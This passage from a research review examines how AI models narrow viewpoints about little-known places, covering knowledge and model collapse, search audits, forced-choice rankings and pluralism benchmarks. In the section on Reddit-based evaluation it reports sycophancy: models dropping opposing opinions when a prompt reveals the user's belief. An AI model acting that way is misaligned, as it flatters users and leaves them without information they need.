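Checking the small models' claims for accuracy would show how much of their variety is made up. Meanwhile, a person asking about a little-known place has good reason to use a large model and ask explicitly whether accounts differ, because its ordinary answer may leave out much of the information it can provide.

### Knowledge collapse

Repetitive answers do more harm if people stop consulting other sources. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) describes how the information available to people can narrow over time, along with their sense of what is worth looking for. A document can remain in an archive but have no influence if everyone thinks visiting is too much trouble.

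Peterson built a simulation to find out when this would happen. It represents all knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each round, 25 simulated people can pay full price for a random draw from the whole curve, pay less for a draw from an AI source, or learn nothing. The AI source covers only the middle of the curve, which in the main version extends 0.75 standard deviations to either side. On a normal curve, that leaves out about 45 per cent of the knowledge.

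Public knowledge consists of the latest hundred draws. People profit when their draw brings it closer to the full curve, so rare knowledge becomes more valuable as others neglect it. They also learn from earlier rounds which source is more profitable. This gives them a reason to return to the expensive source, and the simulation tests whether that is enough to prevent a collapse.

The gap between public knowledge, q, and the full curve, p, is the *Hellinger distance*:

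H(p, q) = √[½ ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx]

The distance runs from 0 for identical curves to 1 for curves that do not overlap. When the AI source cost as much as the full one, the final distance was 0.09. When the AI source was 20 per cent cheaper, the distance was 0.22, which Peterson gives as 2.3 times further from the truth. At half price, the distance was 0.40.

The progressive decline depends on the further assumption that every ten rounds, a new generation takes current public knowledge to be all there is and searches only within that range. Without new generations, the public loses some of what the AI source leaves out, but the loss does not keep growing. The loss is small if the AI source reaches two standard deviations from the middle, and people who quickly learn which source is worth more can offset a moderate discount.

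Peterson calls the curve a metaphor, so the distances are not forecasts. The useful result is that the danger depends on how much the easier source leaves out and how quickly people notice. The comparison by Wright and colleagues is evidence about how much is left out. Models offer a narrower range of claims than web pages, but for famous topics the gap has shrunk, and retrieval reduces it further.

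For thinly documented places, the simulation may be too optimistic about people's ability to correct the problem. In it, anyone who pays enough can draw on all knowledge, but in reality some accounts were never recorded. Even when a record exists, a reader who has never heard of the soldiers has little reason to look for the thesis that mentions them.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) give a similar warning in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, using an economic model. In the model, people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what their community knows. AI advice makes that effort less necessary, so the shared stock of knowledge can shrink. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that this result depends on how sharply people reduce their effort when AI helps them, which nobody has measured. But it finds partial support for the concern in a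 25 per cent decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

### Training on model output

AI answers could become less varied if developers train new models on text that older models wrote. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality and variety *model collapse*.

Chance alone can remove a rare account. Suppose a model gives one explanation of the village's move per answer, in the same proportions as the ten documents, and people publish ten of its answers. The probability that none of them mentions the flood is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. For the soldiers it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. A later model trained only on those ten answers could not recover a missing explanation. If its training text also included the original documents, the flood explanation would still be there, but as a smaller share of the accounts.

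Vanmassenhove (2025), in *Losing our Tail, Again*, describes machine translation experiments in which systems favoured the French masculine *président* over the feminine *présidente*. After repeated training on translated text, the feminine plural *présidentes*, a rare but correct and sometimes necessary word, vanished.

In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) tested whether several different models could slow such a decline. They divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model and trained each copy on its share. The copies then generated new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided again for the next round of training. They repeated this ten times. After each round, they measured how well the models predicted genuine Wikipedia text they had set aside.

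A single model trained on everything did best at first but deteriorated quickly. Four models gave the best average result over all ten rounds. Sixteen models started badly because each had little training text, but they improved over time. Hodel and West attribute this to the exchange of text between models, since output that adds nothing new for the model that wrote it can still be useful to another.

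With a larger model, the single-model system deteriorated more and the best number of models rose to sixteen. Replacing 10 per cent of the generated text with genuine text in each round reduced the deterioration, especially for the single model, but several models still did better than one in the long run.

These models had at most 355 million parameters, and current ones are much larger. They differed only because they were trained on random portions of the same encyclopedia, whereas models built by different communities would also differ in language and sources. The experiment supports having several independent models, but it tested only the prediction of ordinary Wikipedia text, so it does not show whether they would preserve rare accounts, such as the memories of a particular village.

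A similar loop can form without retraining if a model retrieves articles that people generated from its answers. Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this with 1,019 questions in *RAG Collapse*. In one version, a model used real web pages to answer a question, turned one of its answers into an article and replaced one of the pages with it. It then repeated the process.

GPT-5.2 gave ten answers to the question of who the best streamers on the video site Twitch were, and at first they named different people. After five rounds, all ten named the same streamers. One streamer who had appeared in half the answers now appeared in all of them, while another who had appeared frequently was gone. Across three versions of the experiment, 79.6 per cent of 1,528 simulations ended with essentially the same answer every time. This did not happen when the researchers left out the generated articles. The models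 also cited their own articles more often than other pages, even after the researchers controlled for quality.

Druck and Smith work at a marketing firm, and most of their questions asked for the best product, business or person of some kind. The simulations included no new human writing, which makes collapse more likely than on the real web. But the warning is relevant to places with few pages, because one generated article about a village could make up a large share of what a search finds. It also qualifies Wright and colleagues' finding that retrieval helps, a benefit they say may depend on human-written sources.

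### Whether small communities lose out first

In May 2026, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues argued in *Position* that model collapse would affect low-resource communities first and most severely. They used "low-resource" to mean communities that have little text online, or that lack the money and computing power to collect data and train models.

They begin by arguing that generated text could make up a much larger share of a small community's text than of a large one's, even if there is less of it. Generating text is now cheap nearly everywhere, while producing and collecting human text still takes time and money. In an invented example, adding 1,000 generated pages to 1,000 human pages in a small language would make half the total generated, while adding a hundred million to a billion human pages in English would make about 9 per cent generated. Outsiders filled the Greenlandic Wikipedia with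 machine translations, which shows that this can happen.

Communities may also feel pressure to publish generated text, because otherwise their language becomes a smaller part of what models are trained on. But publishing it dilutes their own record and makes the problem worse. Filtering is an uncertain remedy, because programs that detect generated text may also reject unusual but genuine writing.

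Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on how quickly each community adopts AI. If every community had the same share of generated text, large ones might even suffer first, because the loss from generated text grows with the amount of data.

Jarvis and colleagues' own experiment offers little support for their claim. They used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to score how hard sentences in several languages were to predict, then added text that the model had generated. The languages began to look more alike, but the two that changed most were Swedish and Polish, which both have plenty of written text. The researchers call the result preliminary.

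There is also evidence against an imminent collapse. Many of the most dramatic failures occurred when researchers replaced all the human text with generated text in each round. Developers can instead keep the old text and add to it, and Jarvis and colleagues cite work by Kazdan and others (2025) in which models stabilised after a number of generations. They also cite Schaeffer and others (2025), who argue that people might train trillions of models before noticing a collapse. Wright and colleagues also found that answers about well-known topics became more varied between 2022 and 2025, while generated text was spreading across the web.

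Jarvis and colleagues reply that this reassurance assumes plenty of human text, which many communities do not have. Their objection is reasonable but untested. They note that most experiments on model collapse have used theoretical models, tightly controlled data or widely spoken languages. A direct test would train successive models on a small community's writing, mixed with different amounts of generated text, and check after each round which of the community's accounts the models could still give.

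## Audits of AI search and of how places are described

An audit puts realistic questions to a system that people already use and compares the results across places, languages or users. Auditors usually cannot see a commercial chatbot's training text or search rules, so it is easier for them to show that it neglects a place than to explain why. Most audits deal with scarcity, for example by counting local sources or checking local facts, and few examine how a chatbot handles disagreement.

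### News searches in Latin America

Retrieval can make answers more varied, but the gain depends on which pages the system finds. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compares the news sources that search engines and language models return for the same questions. The researchers drew on GDELT, a database that groups news reports from around the world into events. For each of nine countries, they took the 200 events with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest between 29 April and 29 May 2025. They then removed events that did not properly belong to the country, which left 1,901. A model turned each headline into a question, such as where exactly a truck robbery on the highway between Mexico City and Puebla took place.

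The researchers put the questions to Google, Bing and Yahoo, and to four models with web search: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 3 and Perplexity Sonar. They varied the language and location to imitate four kinds of user: a "local" asking from inside the country in its main language, a "tourist" asking from there in English, a "diaspora" user asking from the United States in the country's language, and a "foreigner" asking from the United States in English. They made 49,207 requests in all, then sorted the websites by type and country and kept only news outlets.

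To measure how often a system returns to the same outlets, they calculated an *effective number of outlets*:

C = the average, over all pairs of answers i and j, of |Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| ÷ (|Sᵢ| × |Sⱼ|)

N = 1 ÷ C

Sᵢ is the set of outlets cited in answer i, and |Sᵢ| is the number of outlets in that set. C is the probability that an outlet picked at random from one answer matches an outlet picked at random from another. Suppose a chatbot answers four questions and cites two newspapers each time. If it always cites the same two, C is 1/2 and the effective number of outlets, 1/C, is 2. If every answer cites one national paper plus a second paper that no other answer uses, C is 1/4 and the effective number is 4, although the chatbot has cited five papers in all. The measure closely resembles the Hill number with q = 2, which gives the most weight to common items.

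These are the effective numbers for questions about events in the same country.

| System | Local user | Foreigner |
|---|---|---|
| Bing | 53.6 | 87.1 |
| Yahoo | 44.9 | 82.6 |
| Google | 24.3 | 79.9 |
| Grok 3 | 42.3 | 44.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.2 | 32.7 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 18.4 | 34.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.1 | 11.8 |

When the questions were in English, every model drew on fewer outlets than every search engine. Results for local-language questions were more mixed. Kerche and colleagues write that Grok drew on more outlets than search engines for these questions, and that Claude did so for local users. The table supports this for Google but not for Bing or Yahoo. Grok did draw on more outlets than all three search engines in one comparison, which pooled all nine countries for diaspora users asking in the local language. Missing data also complicate the ranking, because Bing's results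 for Brazil were unavailable and Claude's search did not cover four of the countries.

Search engines gave a narrower selection of outlets to people who asked in the local language than to people who asked in English. On average, local users got 42 fewer effective outlets than foreigners, and with Google the difference was more than threefold.

The share of domestic news, meaning news from outlets in the country where the event took place, was also low. For local users, search engines returned 41.3 per cent domestic news. The table shows each model's difference from the search engine average, in percentage points. Differences in brackets could be due to chance.

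| Model | Local | Diaspora | Tourist | Foreigner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −3.6 | (+1.5) | +5.9 | +3.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −9.2 | −4.1 | (+1.0) | (−0.4) |
| Grok 3 | −9.5 | +2.1 | −7.6 | −2.3 |
| Perplexity Sonar | −11.6 | −1.5 | −3.7 | +1.8 |

Local users were the only group for whom all four models returned less domestic news than the search engines did. Even for them, GPT-4o mini returned about as much as Google, which returned the least of the three search engines. Grok gave local users the highest effective number of outlets of any model, but its domestic share was well below that of the search engines.

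Countries with more registered websites generally had a higher share of domestic news. Only Brazil and Argentina averaged above 50 per cent, which suggests that the models worsen an existing shortage on the web.

### What counting outlets leaves out

The models in this audit were small or already old when the results appeared in November 2026, so current chatbots may search differently. The counts are also not fully comparable across models, because Kerche and colleagues could see only the sources that GPT-4o mini cited but counted every page the other models retrieved, including pages their answers didn't use.

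Some of the questions are poor tests of domestic coverage. One question about Venezuela concerns a judge's ruling on deportations from Texas, and one about Mexico concerns weekend events in the Quad Cities, in the American Midwest. US outlets are the obvious sources for both. Such questions lower the domestic share for every system, so they affect the 41.3 per cent figure more than they affect the gap between search engines and models.

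The researchers did not check which viewpoints the answers contained. One of their sample questions was how the Colombian government responded to a UN warning that Indigenous groups faced extinction. A national newspaper in Bogotá and a news site run by one of those groups would both count as domestic, though they might report the matter very differently. The wording also matters because the question is about the government's response, not what the groups say.

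In another example, Grok's answer about a US Air Force veteran freed by Venezuela repeats his family's description of him as "wrongfully detained". The first six sources Grok cited were five American news organisations and one Indian newspaper. A Venezuelan outlet might have given the government's reasons for holding him, although a question about his family naturally leads to American sources.

A chatbot could score very well on both measures and still omit the residents' account of the resettled village. The eight news websites that copied the ministry's report would count as eight domestic outlets, while the thesis containing the interviews would not count because it is not news. The audit also excluded events with fewer than five mentions, which removed many of the most thinly documented ones.

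More domestic news is not always better, because where a government controls the press, a foreign or exiled outlet may be the only one to publish what villagers say. Kerche and colleagues recommend mixing local and international sources because outside perspectives can improve the discussion of domestic issues.

### Ranking places by forced choice

Other audits examine what a model associates with a place when it does not search. For *The silicon gaze* (January 2026), Kerche, Zook and Graham sent 20.3 million queries to GPT-4o mini. Each asked the model to choose between two places, as in "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" The queries covered 311 kinds of comparison, on subjects from bread to political stability. The places included 197 countries, and states, cities and neighbourhoods in a few countries.

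The researchers instructed the model to reply with only a name and added, "You have to pick one." They asked about each pair twice, reversing the order the second time. If the model chose Germany over Brazil both times, Germany gained a point and Brazil lost one. If its choice changed with the order, both scores stayed the same. Ranking all 197 countries on one quality took 38,612 queries (197 × 196).

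When the model chose where people were "smarter", high-income countries ranked near the top. Most African countries were in the lowest group, and Chad came last. Within Brazil, richer states such as São Paulo ranked far above Amazonas and Maranhão. In London, New York and Rio de Janeiro, the model tended to choose whiter or wealthier neighbourhoods as having more beautiful people.

Kerche, Zook and Graham explain the rankings through five overlapping biases. Among these, *availability bias* favours places with plenty of accessible text, mostly in English. France came first for bread, while sub-Saharan Africa ranked poorly despite its own baking traditions. *Pattern bias* leads the model to repeat words that often occur together, such as "smart" and the name of a rich country. *Trope bias* leads it to repeat familiar clichés, which may be why Costa Rica, with its slogan "pura vida", came first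 for "vibes". With *proxy bias*, something easy to count stands in for a quality that is hard to measure. The ranking for entrepreneurial spirit seemed to follow venture capital, which misses informal businesses.

The fifth, *averaging bias*, is the most relevant to viewpoint loss. A model with this bias condenses many different descriptions of a place into one widely acceptable summary and drops the less common ones. According to the three researchers, this can raise or lower the ranking of a thinly documented place. Nigeria ranked highly for music, which they attribute to a few world-famous artists such as Fela Kuti. Those few artists stand in for the whole country's music. Western Sahara came last for musicians, as if its thin record meant it had no music, although recordings of Sahrawi guitar music exist online.

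These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them. A one-word answer does not show how the model reached it, and the researchers call their discussion interpretive. The biases are also hard to tell apart. The researchers present Iran's first place for poetry as a case of averaging, but elsewhere they list "beautiful Persian poetry" as an example of a trope. Many readers of Hafez would also agree with the ranking. Demonstrating averaging would require comparing a model's full description of a place with the range of accounts in its sources.

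### What forced rankings can show

Chatbots usually avoid blunt comparisons, so a forced choice can reveal associations that would not appear in a polite answer. Those associations could matter when software uses a model to choose between places, for example to shortlist cities for a new office.

The rankings do not show how strong the preferences are. The researchers set the sampling temperature to 0.1, which makes a model choose its most likely answer almost every time. If a model at the normal setting of 1 would choose Germany over Brazil 60 per cent of the time, at 0.1 it would choose Germany about 98 per cent of the time. A country could therefore come last even if the model only slightly prefers every other country to it.

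The forced choice also prevented the model from replying that residents disagree about whether a city is safe, or that nobody has asked them. The instructions caused this omission, so it is not evidence that the model would leave out disagreement in an ordinary answer.

An OpenAI spokesperson made a similar objection in a statement quoted in Axios' *What ChatGPT secretly thinks about San Diego* (2026), saying forced-choice prompts and older models don't reflect typical use or current behaviour. Kerche, Zook and Graham acknowledge that their prompt suppresses nuance and that specific rankings may change as the models do. But they also asked ChatGPT an ordinary question, "What is the best country in the world?" It gave a long answer with several criteria instead of a single winner, yet the countries it named were all high-income and mostly Western. This is only one conversation, but it suggests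 that a more carefully worded answer doesn't necessarily include a wider range of places.

### Omission and simplification

Zook told the University of Kentucky that the project was concerned with places and communities that are "consistently overlooked or devalued". Forced-choice questions can detect only devaluation, because every question named both places and the model could not overlook either.

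Qadri and colleagues tested for omission by examining which places appeared in travel recommendations. They tested separately for simplification by examining which aspects of a place a model described.

The 280 recommendations included no city in Western Africa, but how surprising this is depends on the share one expects the region to have. It has roughly 5 per cent of the world's population, so a list in proportion to population would include about 14 of its cities. If the expected share were 1 per cent, because few tourists go there, the expected number would be about 3, and a random list would include no city there about 6 per cent of the time. An auditor has to justify the expected share before calling an absence a fault.

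Models can also omit places that they evidently know. Liu, Janowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Geographic Bias and Diversity in AI Evaluation*, review experiments in which models repeatedly choose the same few places. ChatGPT-4o favoured Canada when asked to name a country, and GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured Japan when asked to describe people in a country of its choice. Raising the sampling temperature generally widened the range of places, but Liu and colleagues warn that this might reduce accuracy.

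The same review describes a version of Hill numbers that allows for how similar the items are. With q = 2, the adjusted diversity is

D = 1 ÷ Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ zᵢⱼ pⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of two items, and zᵢⱼ is their similarity, from 0 to 1. Two equally common accounts of a flood that disagree only about which river rose might have a similarity of 0.8. They would then count as 1.11 accounts instead of 2. The similarity scores need checking because sentence encoders can rate a statement and its denial as very similar. If a program gave "by choice" and "not by choice" a similarity of 0.94, the two would count as only 1.03 accounts, and the count would barely reflect their disagreement.

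Simplification is closer to viewpoint loss than omission is. Readers of a list of travel destinations know that it has to leave out nearly every village, but someone who asks about a particular village has no warning that the answer describes it from only one side.

### Small places and local records

LocalBench, the test of US counties by Gao and colleagues, combined rural and urban counties in its accuracy figures. *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?* (Gao and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) separated them, using more than 12,000 questions drawn from census data, local news and social media. On questions from the news, models did better for urban places than for rural ones. On questions from social media, models did worse for dense cities, which the researchers attribute to slang and complicated conversations. An audit's conclusion about whether models neglect rural places could therefore depend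 on whether its questions come from newspapers or social media.

The models also did better on concrete questions about a place than on questions about relationships in a community or how its members see it. Many local disputes concern those relationships and views, so a model could answer questions about a village's roads and buildings well but give little information about why its people left.

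Newspapers and Reddit threads leave out what people have never published. In *Collective Narrative Grounding*, Gao, Yousufi and Thebault-Spieker (2026) collected stories from 24 Atlanta residents in three workshops. Participants marked places that mattered to them on a large satellite image of their neighbourhood and described what had happened there. One described walking home from a festival for almost an hour in muddy boots, without proper pavements.

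The researchers then wrote 20 factual questions based on the workshops and put them to GPT-5 without giving it the stories. A researcher and someone with local knowledge independently judged the answers. Four were fully correct, twelve were vague or only partly correct, and three were wrong. The paper does not account for the twentieth answer. Typical errors included naming the wrong local official and confusing nearby places.

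The residents' stories often contained the missing facts, but that is to be expected because the questions came from the same workshops. The researchers did not test whether giving the stories to GPT-5 would improve its answers. They also chose questions that were likely to have objective answers, which excludes most disagreements. In another story, a student challenged the idea that people couldn't go to a downtown campus after eight in the evening. Residents may well disagree about whether the area is safe at night, so that question would not have fitted the test.

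The proposed database could preserve such differences. Each story would have a status, such as "disputed", and links to stories that support or contradict it. A chatbot that retrieved a story could follow those links to the opposing version.

### Hawaiian history in the classroom

For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four workshops with 22 public school teachers on the Hawaiian island of Oʻahu. They showed the teachers chatbot answers, including one from ChatGPT about Captain James Cook's relationship with Hawaiʻi. The answer stated that Hawaiians first welcomed Cook, that tensions grew, and that his visit "ended tragically" with his death in 1779. It omitted Cook's attempt to kidnap Kalaniʻōpuʻu, the ruling chief of the island of Hawaiʻi, and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Hawaiians. Published histories record both, so a lack of documents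 cannot explain the omissions.

Teachers gave similar examples from their own experience. One complained that chatbots described American involvement in Hawaiʻi from the US government's side and left out the perspective of Queen Liliʻuokalani. Another had asked ChatGPT to organise *moʻolelo*, traditional Hawaiian stories, for the school year, but it confused the story of how Māui found the islands with the one in which he catches the sun. This was a factual error rather than a missing viewpoint, and the teacher noticed it by comparing the answer with the version the class had read.

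Half the teachers said they had encountered biased answers in their work. That figure doesn't measure how often chatbots give such answers, because the group was small and the figure is a share of teachers, not of answers. The teachers' ideas are useful for the study's purpose, which was to design tools for checking chatbots. They wanted to see whether an answer presented Western narratives or Native Hawaiian experiences, and to see the genealogy of each source, meaning where its knowledge came from.

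No published audit appears to have listed the accounts in a community's oral, archival or local-language record and counted how many appear in ordinary chatbot answers. The Atlanta study scored answers against residents' knowledge but covered only facts, while the Hawaiʻi study concerned viewpoints but did not score a set of answers. An audit could combine the two by asking chatbots why the village moved and having former residents check each answer for the accounts they know.

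Such an audit would need the community's consent. Zhao and colleagues note that many Indigenous communities want to control how others use their knowledge, partly because companies have taken cultural material to train AI and given nothing back. Some accounts may be missing from chatbots because the people who hold them prefer to keep them out. An evaluator could respect this by sending the chatbot only the questions and leaving the list of accounts with the community, whose members would mark the answers.

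## Comparisons with what people say

In the example of the resettled village, none of the ten documents mentions the story that two elders secretly sold the land, so a researcher can learn of it only by asking former residents. An open question such as "Why did the village move?" lets residents mention the sale, whereas "Did you leave by choice, or did soldiers force you out?" offers them only the accounts the researcher already knows. A follow-up such as "Does anyone tell it differently?" can prompt them to mention accounts held by people who are not present.

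Unwritten accounts are probably common. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) point out that 37 per cent of the world's population has never used the internet and that some cultures prioritise oral traditions over writing.

Studies that compare model answers with what people say have mostly avoided thinly documented communities. They use widely discussed subjects and respondents who are easy to reach online, so they provide evidence about how models handle disagreement but very little about how a shortage of written sources affects model answers.

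### Asking people whether an answer represents them

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how many viewpoints a single answer represents by asking the people who hold them. For their test, OvertonBench, they recruited 1,208 English speakers in the United States whose mix of age, gender, ethnicity and political party matched the country's. Of the test's 60 questions, 15 were political, on subjects such as tariffs and the death penalty. The other 45 concerned everyday values, such as whether piracy is theft and whether children should look after their parents in old age.

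Each participant answered three questions, so each question had about 60 respondents. They first wrote their own view, then rated answers from eight models on how well each represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). Finally, they voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other participants.

A program grouped people who voted alike, so the researchers did not have to define the viewpoints in advance. It found an average of 9.6 groups per political question and 7.1 per other question. A group counted as represented if its members gave the answer an average rating of at least 4. A model's score is the average share of groups that its answers represented, and a second version weights each group by its size. On gun control, for example, o4-mini's answer represented two of the six groups. Those two groups contained about 66 per cent of the participants,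 so the answer scored 0.33 unweighted and 0.66 weighted. The other seven models' answers represented none of the groups.

| | Share of groups represented | Weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| o4-mini | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 | 0.48 |
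| Gemma 3 27B | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| All eight answers combined | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Only the largest group, every time | 0.17 | 0.52 |

A typical answer represented about four groups in ten. The models often failed to satisfy even the largest group, so neglect of minorities does not fully explain the low scores. As the last row shows, a hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have beaten seven of the eight models on the weighted score.

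A rating of 3 may mean that the answer mentioned the view too briefly or in the wrong tone, not only that it left the view out. The ratings can therefore reflect tone, which a count of accounts ignores. But a former resident might also mark down a fair answer because it includes a version he considers a lie, and the ratings don't distinguish that complaint from a complaint about how the answer treated his own view.

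Very small groups are another problem. On a question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer represented four of the eight groups, but those four contained only 6.8 per cent of the participants. With about 60 people per question, that is one person in each group. The model's entire unweighted score of 0.5 therefore came from four people, who may have had real minority viewpoints or may just have voted unusually. The groups also overlap, since people approved of 85 per cent of the statements from their own group and 49 per cent of those from other groups.

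The evidence for ranking the models is also weak. Only Gemma's unweighted score differed significantly from the average, and the order changed with the subject. DeepSeek V3 scored highest on the values questions and lowest on the political ones.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues later used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict how participants would have rated newer models' answers to the political questions. The predicted scores were 0.35 for Grok-4, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro, the lowest of all eleven models. These predictions are less certain than scores based on people's own ratings. On the same questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a predicted score of 0.33 but scored 0.23 when people rated it. The scores describe only models from 2025 or earlier.

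### Coverage and political neutrality

An answer can look neutral because it contains almost no information. "The village moved in the spring" would offend nobody, but it leaves out every account of why people left. An answer that does include several strong positions may seem slanted to some readers.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues looked for this pattern in seven models that Sean Westwood and others had tested earlier by asking people to compare pairs of answers and judge their political slant. Across the 15 questions used in both studies, the models that people saw as more neutral tended to represent fewer groups (correlation −0.41).

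*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) treats this result as proof that pluralism is more than producing safe, centrist answers. Seven models are far too few to prove it. If neutrality and coverage were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would still occur by chance about 36 per cent of the time. One model, o4-mini, probably accounts for much of the pattern, since it had the highest coverage of the seven and ranked second most slanted in the earlier study. The distinction is still sound, because it follows from what the two scores measure. It is not known whether training a model to seem neutral makes it omit more viewpoints.

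### Opinions that people volunteer

Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, compared AI answers with opinions that people had volunteered on Reddit, rather than with responses to questions chosen by survey designers. They collected about 1,200 threads from three forums covering economics, politics and personal disputes. Their method, PluralEval, splits the comments into single opinions and groups these into distinct viewpoints. A language model then judges which viewpoints an AI answer expresses.

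The main finding is that answers covered fewer viewpoints when the prompt revealed what the user believed. Models tend to agree with the user, which is known as *sycophancy*, and here this tendency led them to leave out opposing opinions. In a related test, GPT-4.1 had to pick the more popular of two opinions from the forum on personal disputes. Its accuracy fell from 77.4 to 71.2 per cent when the prompt included a user's belief.

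This could easily affect someone asking about a little-known place. A student who writes "My textbook says the villagers moved by choice. Can you tell me more?" may be less likely to hear about the soldiers than one who asks why the village moved. The student with the textbook needs to hear about them more, because she has already read the official account.

The coverage scores are probably too high. Two people checked 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 80 per cent of them. Mundada and colleagues told reviewers that the judge was mostly too lenient, accepting subtly different opinions on the same topic as matches. For the village, such a judge might accept "officials put pressure on families" as a match for "soldiers forced families out". One reviewer objected that the main test pooled several answers to each question, although a user normally sees only one. Reddit's users are also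 not typical of the public, so Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe their results as specific to that platform.

### Covering every topic but few combinations of opinion

Readers of the same book may raise the same points but combine them differently. One may love the characters and forgive the slow plot, while another admires the writing and cannot stand the hero. In a June 2026 study of book reviews, Majer and colleagues counted how many of the human reviewers' points appeared in the generated reviews. They also sorted the human reviews of each book into five kinds, by the mix of points in each, and counted how many kinds the models produced. These are the results for some of the models, in per cent.

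| Reviews | Points covered | Kinds of review covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5, plain prompt | 71.8 | 28.5 |
| Gemini 2.5, writing as invented people | 97.9 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, writing as invented people | 65.5 | 50.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B, high temperature | 83.8 | 51.6 |
| Other human reviewers | not reported | 97.6 |

Telling Gemini to write each review as a different invented person brought its coverage of points to almost 98 per cent. But its reviews of a given book still fell into fewer than two of the five kinds on average, while reviews by other people fell into nearly all five.

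A viewpoint on the village's move can also combine several claims. A resident might say that soldiers forced her out, that the new house was better than the old one, and that the state still had no right to the land. A chatbot could mention all three points across many answers but never combine them as she does.

Neither column measures only opinion. A group of sentences could include both praise and criticism of the same thing, so a model could cover that point without expressing both opinions. For example, one group of remarks calling a book a must-read also included one from a reader who wondered why it was on so many lists. The sorting into kinds also used the number of sentences on each point, so the models may have scored lower partly because their reviews were more uniform in length.

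A shortage of reviews in the training data cannot explain the gap. Majer and colleagues estimated that one public collection of web text, used to train the OLMo models, contained about 150,000 reviews from the same website as the human reviews in their study. These models had plenty of varied opinions to learn from but still wrote only a few kinds of reviews.

### Models that speak for a group

Some researchers and companies have tried to save money by generating survey answers with models instead of surveying people. This is appealing for a remote village, where interviews are slow and expensive.

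Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested this with 3,200 participants and 16 identities in the United States, such as Black women, non-binary people, people with impaired vision and members of Generation Z. Some participants answered as themselves, while others imitated a group they did not belong to. The researchers also instructed four models to speak from the perspective of someone with each identity. The nine questions included what life is like for the group in American society and what the person thinks about immigration. The researchers collected 100 free-text answers from each source for each identity, then compared them using several measures of variety and similarity.

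Nearly every comparison found the models' answers less varied than those of group members. Each answer was also rated on a five-point scale, such as from liberal to conservative. A set of 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five points. When asked about being non-binary, the models repeatedly mentioned the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. Human participants gave more complicated answers, and one reported using both "he" and "they".

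The models also sometimes sounded like outsiders. On the question about life in America, their answers as people with impaired vision were closer to other people's imitations than to the group's own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it said it could not fully see images of crowds at the border. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson suggest that this happens because writers rarely state their identity, so text that names a group is often written by someone outside it. Thinly documented places have the same problem, since outsiders often wrote most of their sources. A model that plays a former resident may repeat what a journalist imagined residents would say.

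These experiments ran in July and August 2023, on models that are now long out of date. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson predicted that newer models would have the same faults as long as developers trained them to predict online text. Later work gives that prediction some support. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), Lutz, Sen and colleagues had five open models describe themselves as members of 15 groups. The self-descriptions were least varied for non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern characters. The answers were less stereotyped when the prompt used a name such as "Ms. Hernandez" instead of a label, or set out the character's background as an interview. The experiment included no self-descriptions by real people, so it shows that models give some groups less varied descriptions than others, but not how much less varied these are than what people say about themselves.

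*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) does include a human benchmark, though for creative tasks. In Harry Potter fan fiction, a new sample of human passages included close matches for 89 per cent of the passages in the reference collection. The same number of passages from a model included close matches for 47 per cent on average. The models fell furthest behind on the most unusual human writing, and each model added to a pool helped less than the one before. This resembles the loss of rare accounts, but stories differ from testimony, and the five models were fairly small.

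### How many people to ask

For a small community, the practical question is how many residents an evaluator would have to interview. Suppose that a share p of the residents hold a view, and that each respondent is a random choice who will mention the view if he or she holds it. The probability that n respondents all fail to mention it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of hearing the view at least once, this must be no more than 0.05, so

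n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Share of people who hold the view | Random respondents needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

With about 60 people per question, OvertonBench was large enough to pick up most views held by at least 5 per cent of the population it sampled. It had only a 45 per cent chance of including anyone who held a given view shared by 1 per cent.

Slightly fewer respondents are needed in a very small community, because the interviewer never draws the same person twice. In a village of 130 people, 26 respondents are enough to pick up a view held by 13 villagers, though that is still a fifth of the population to interview.

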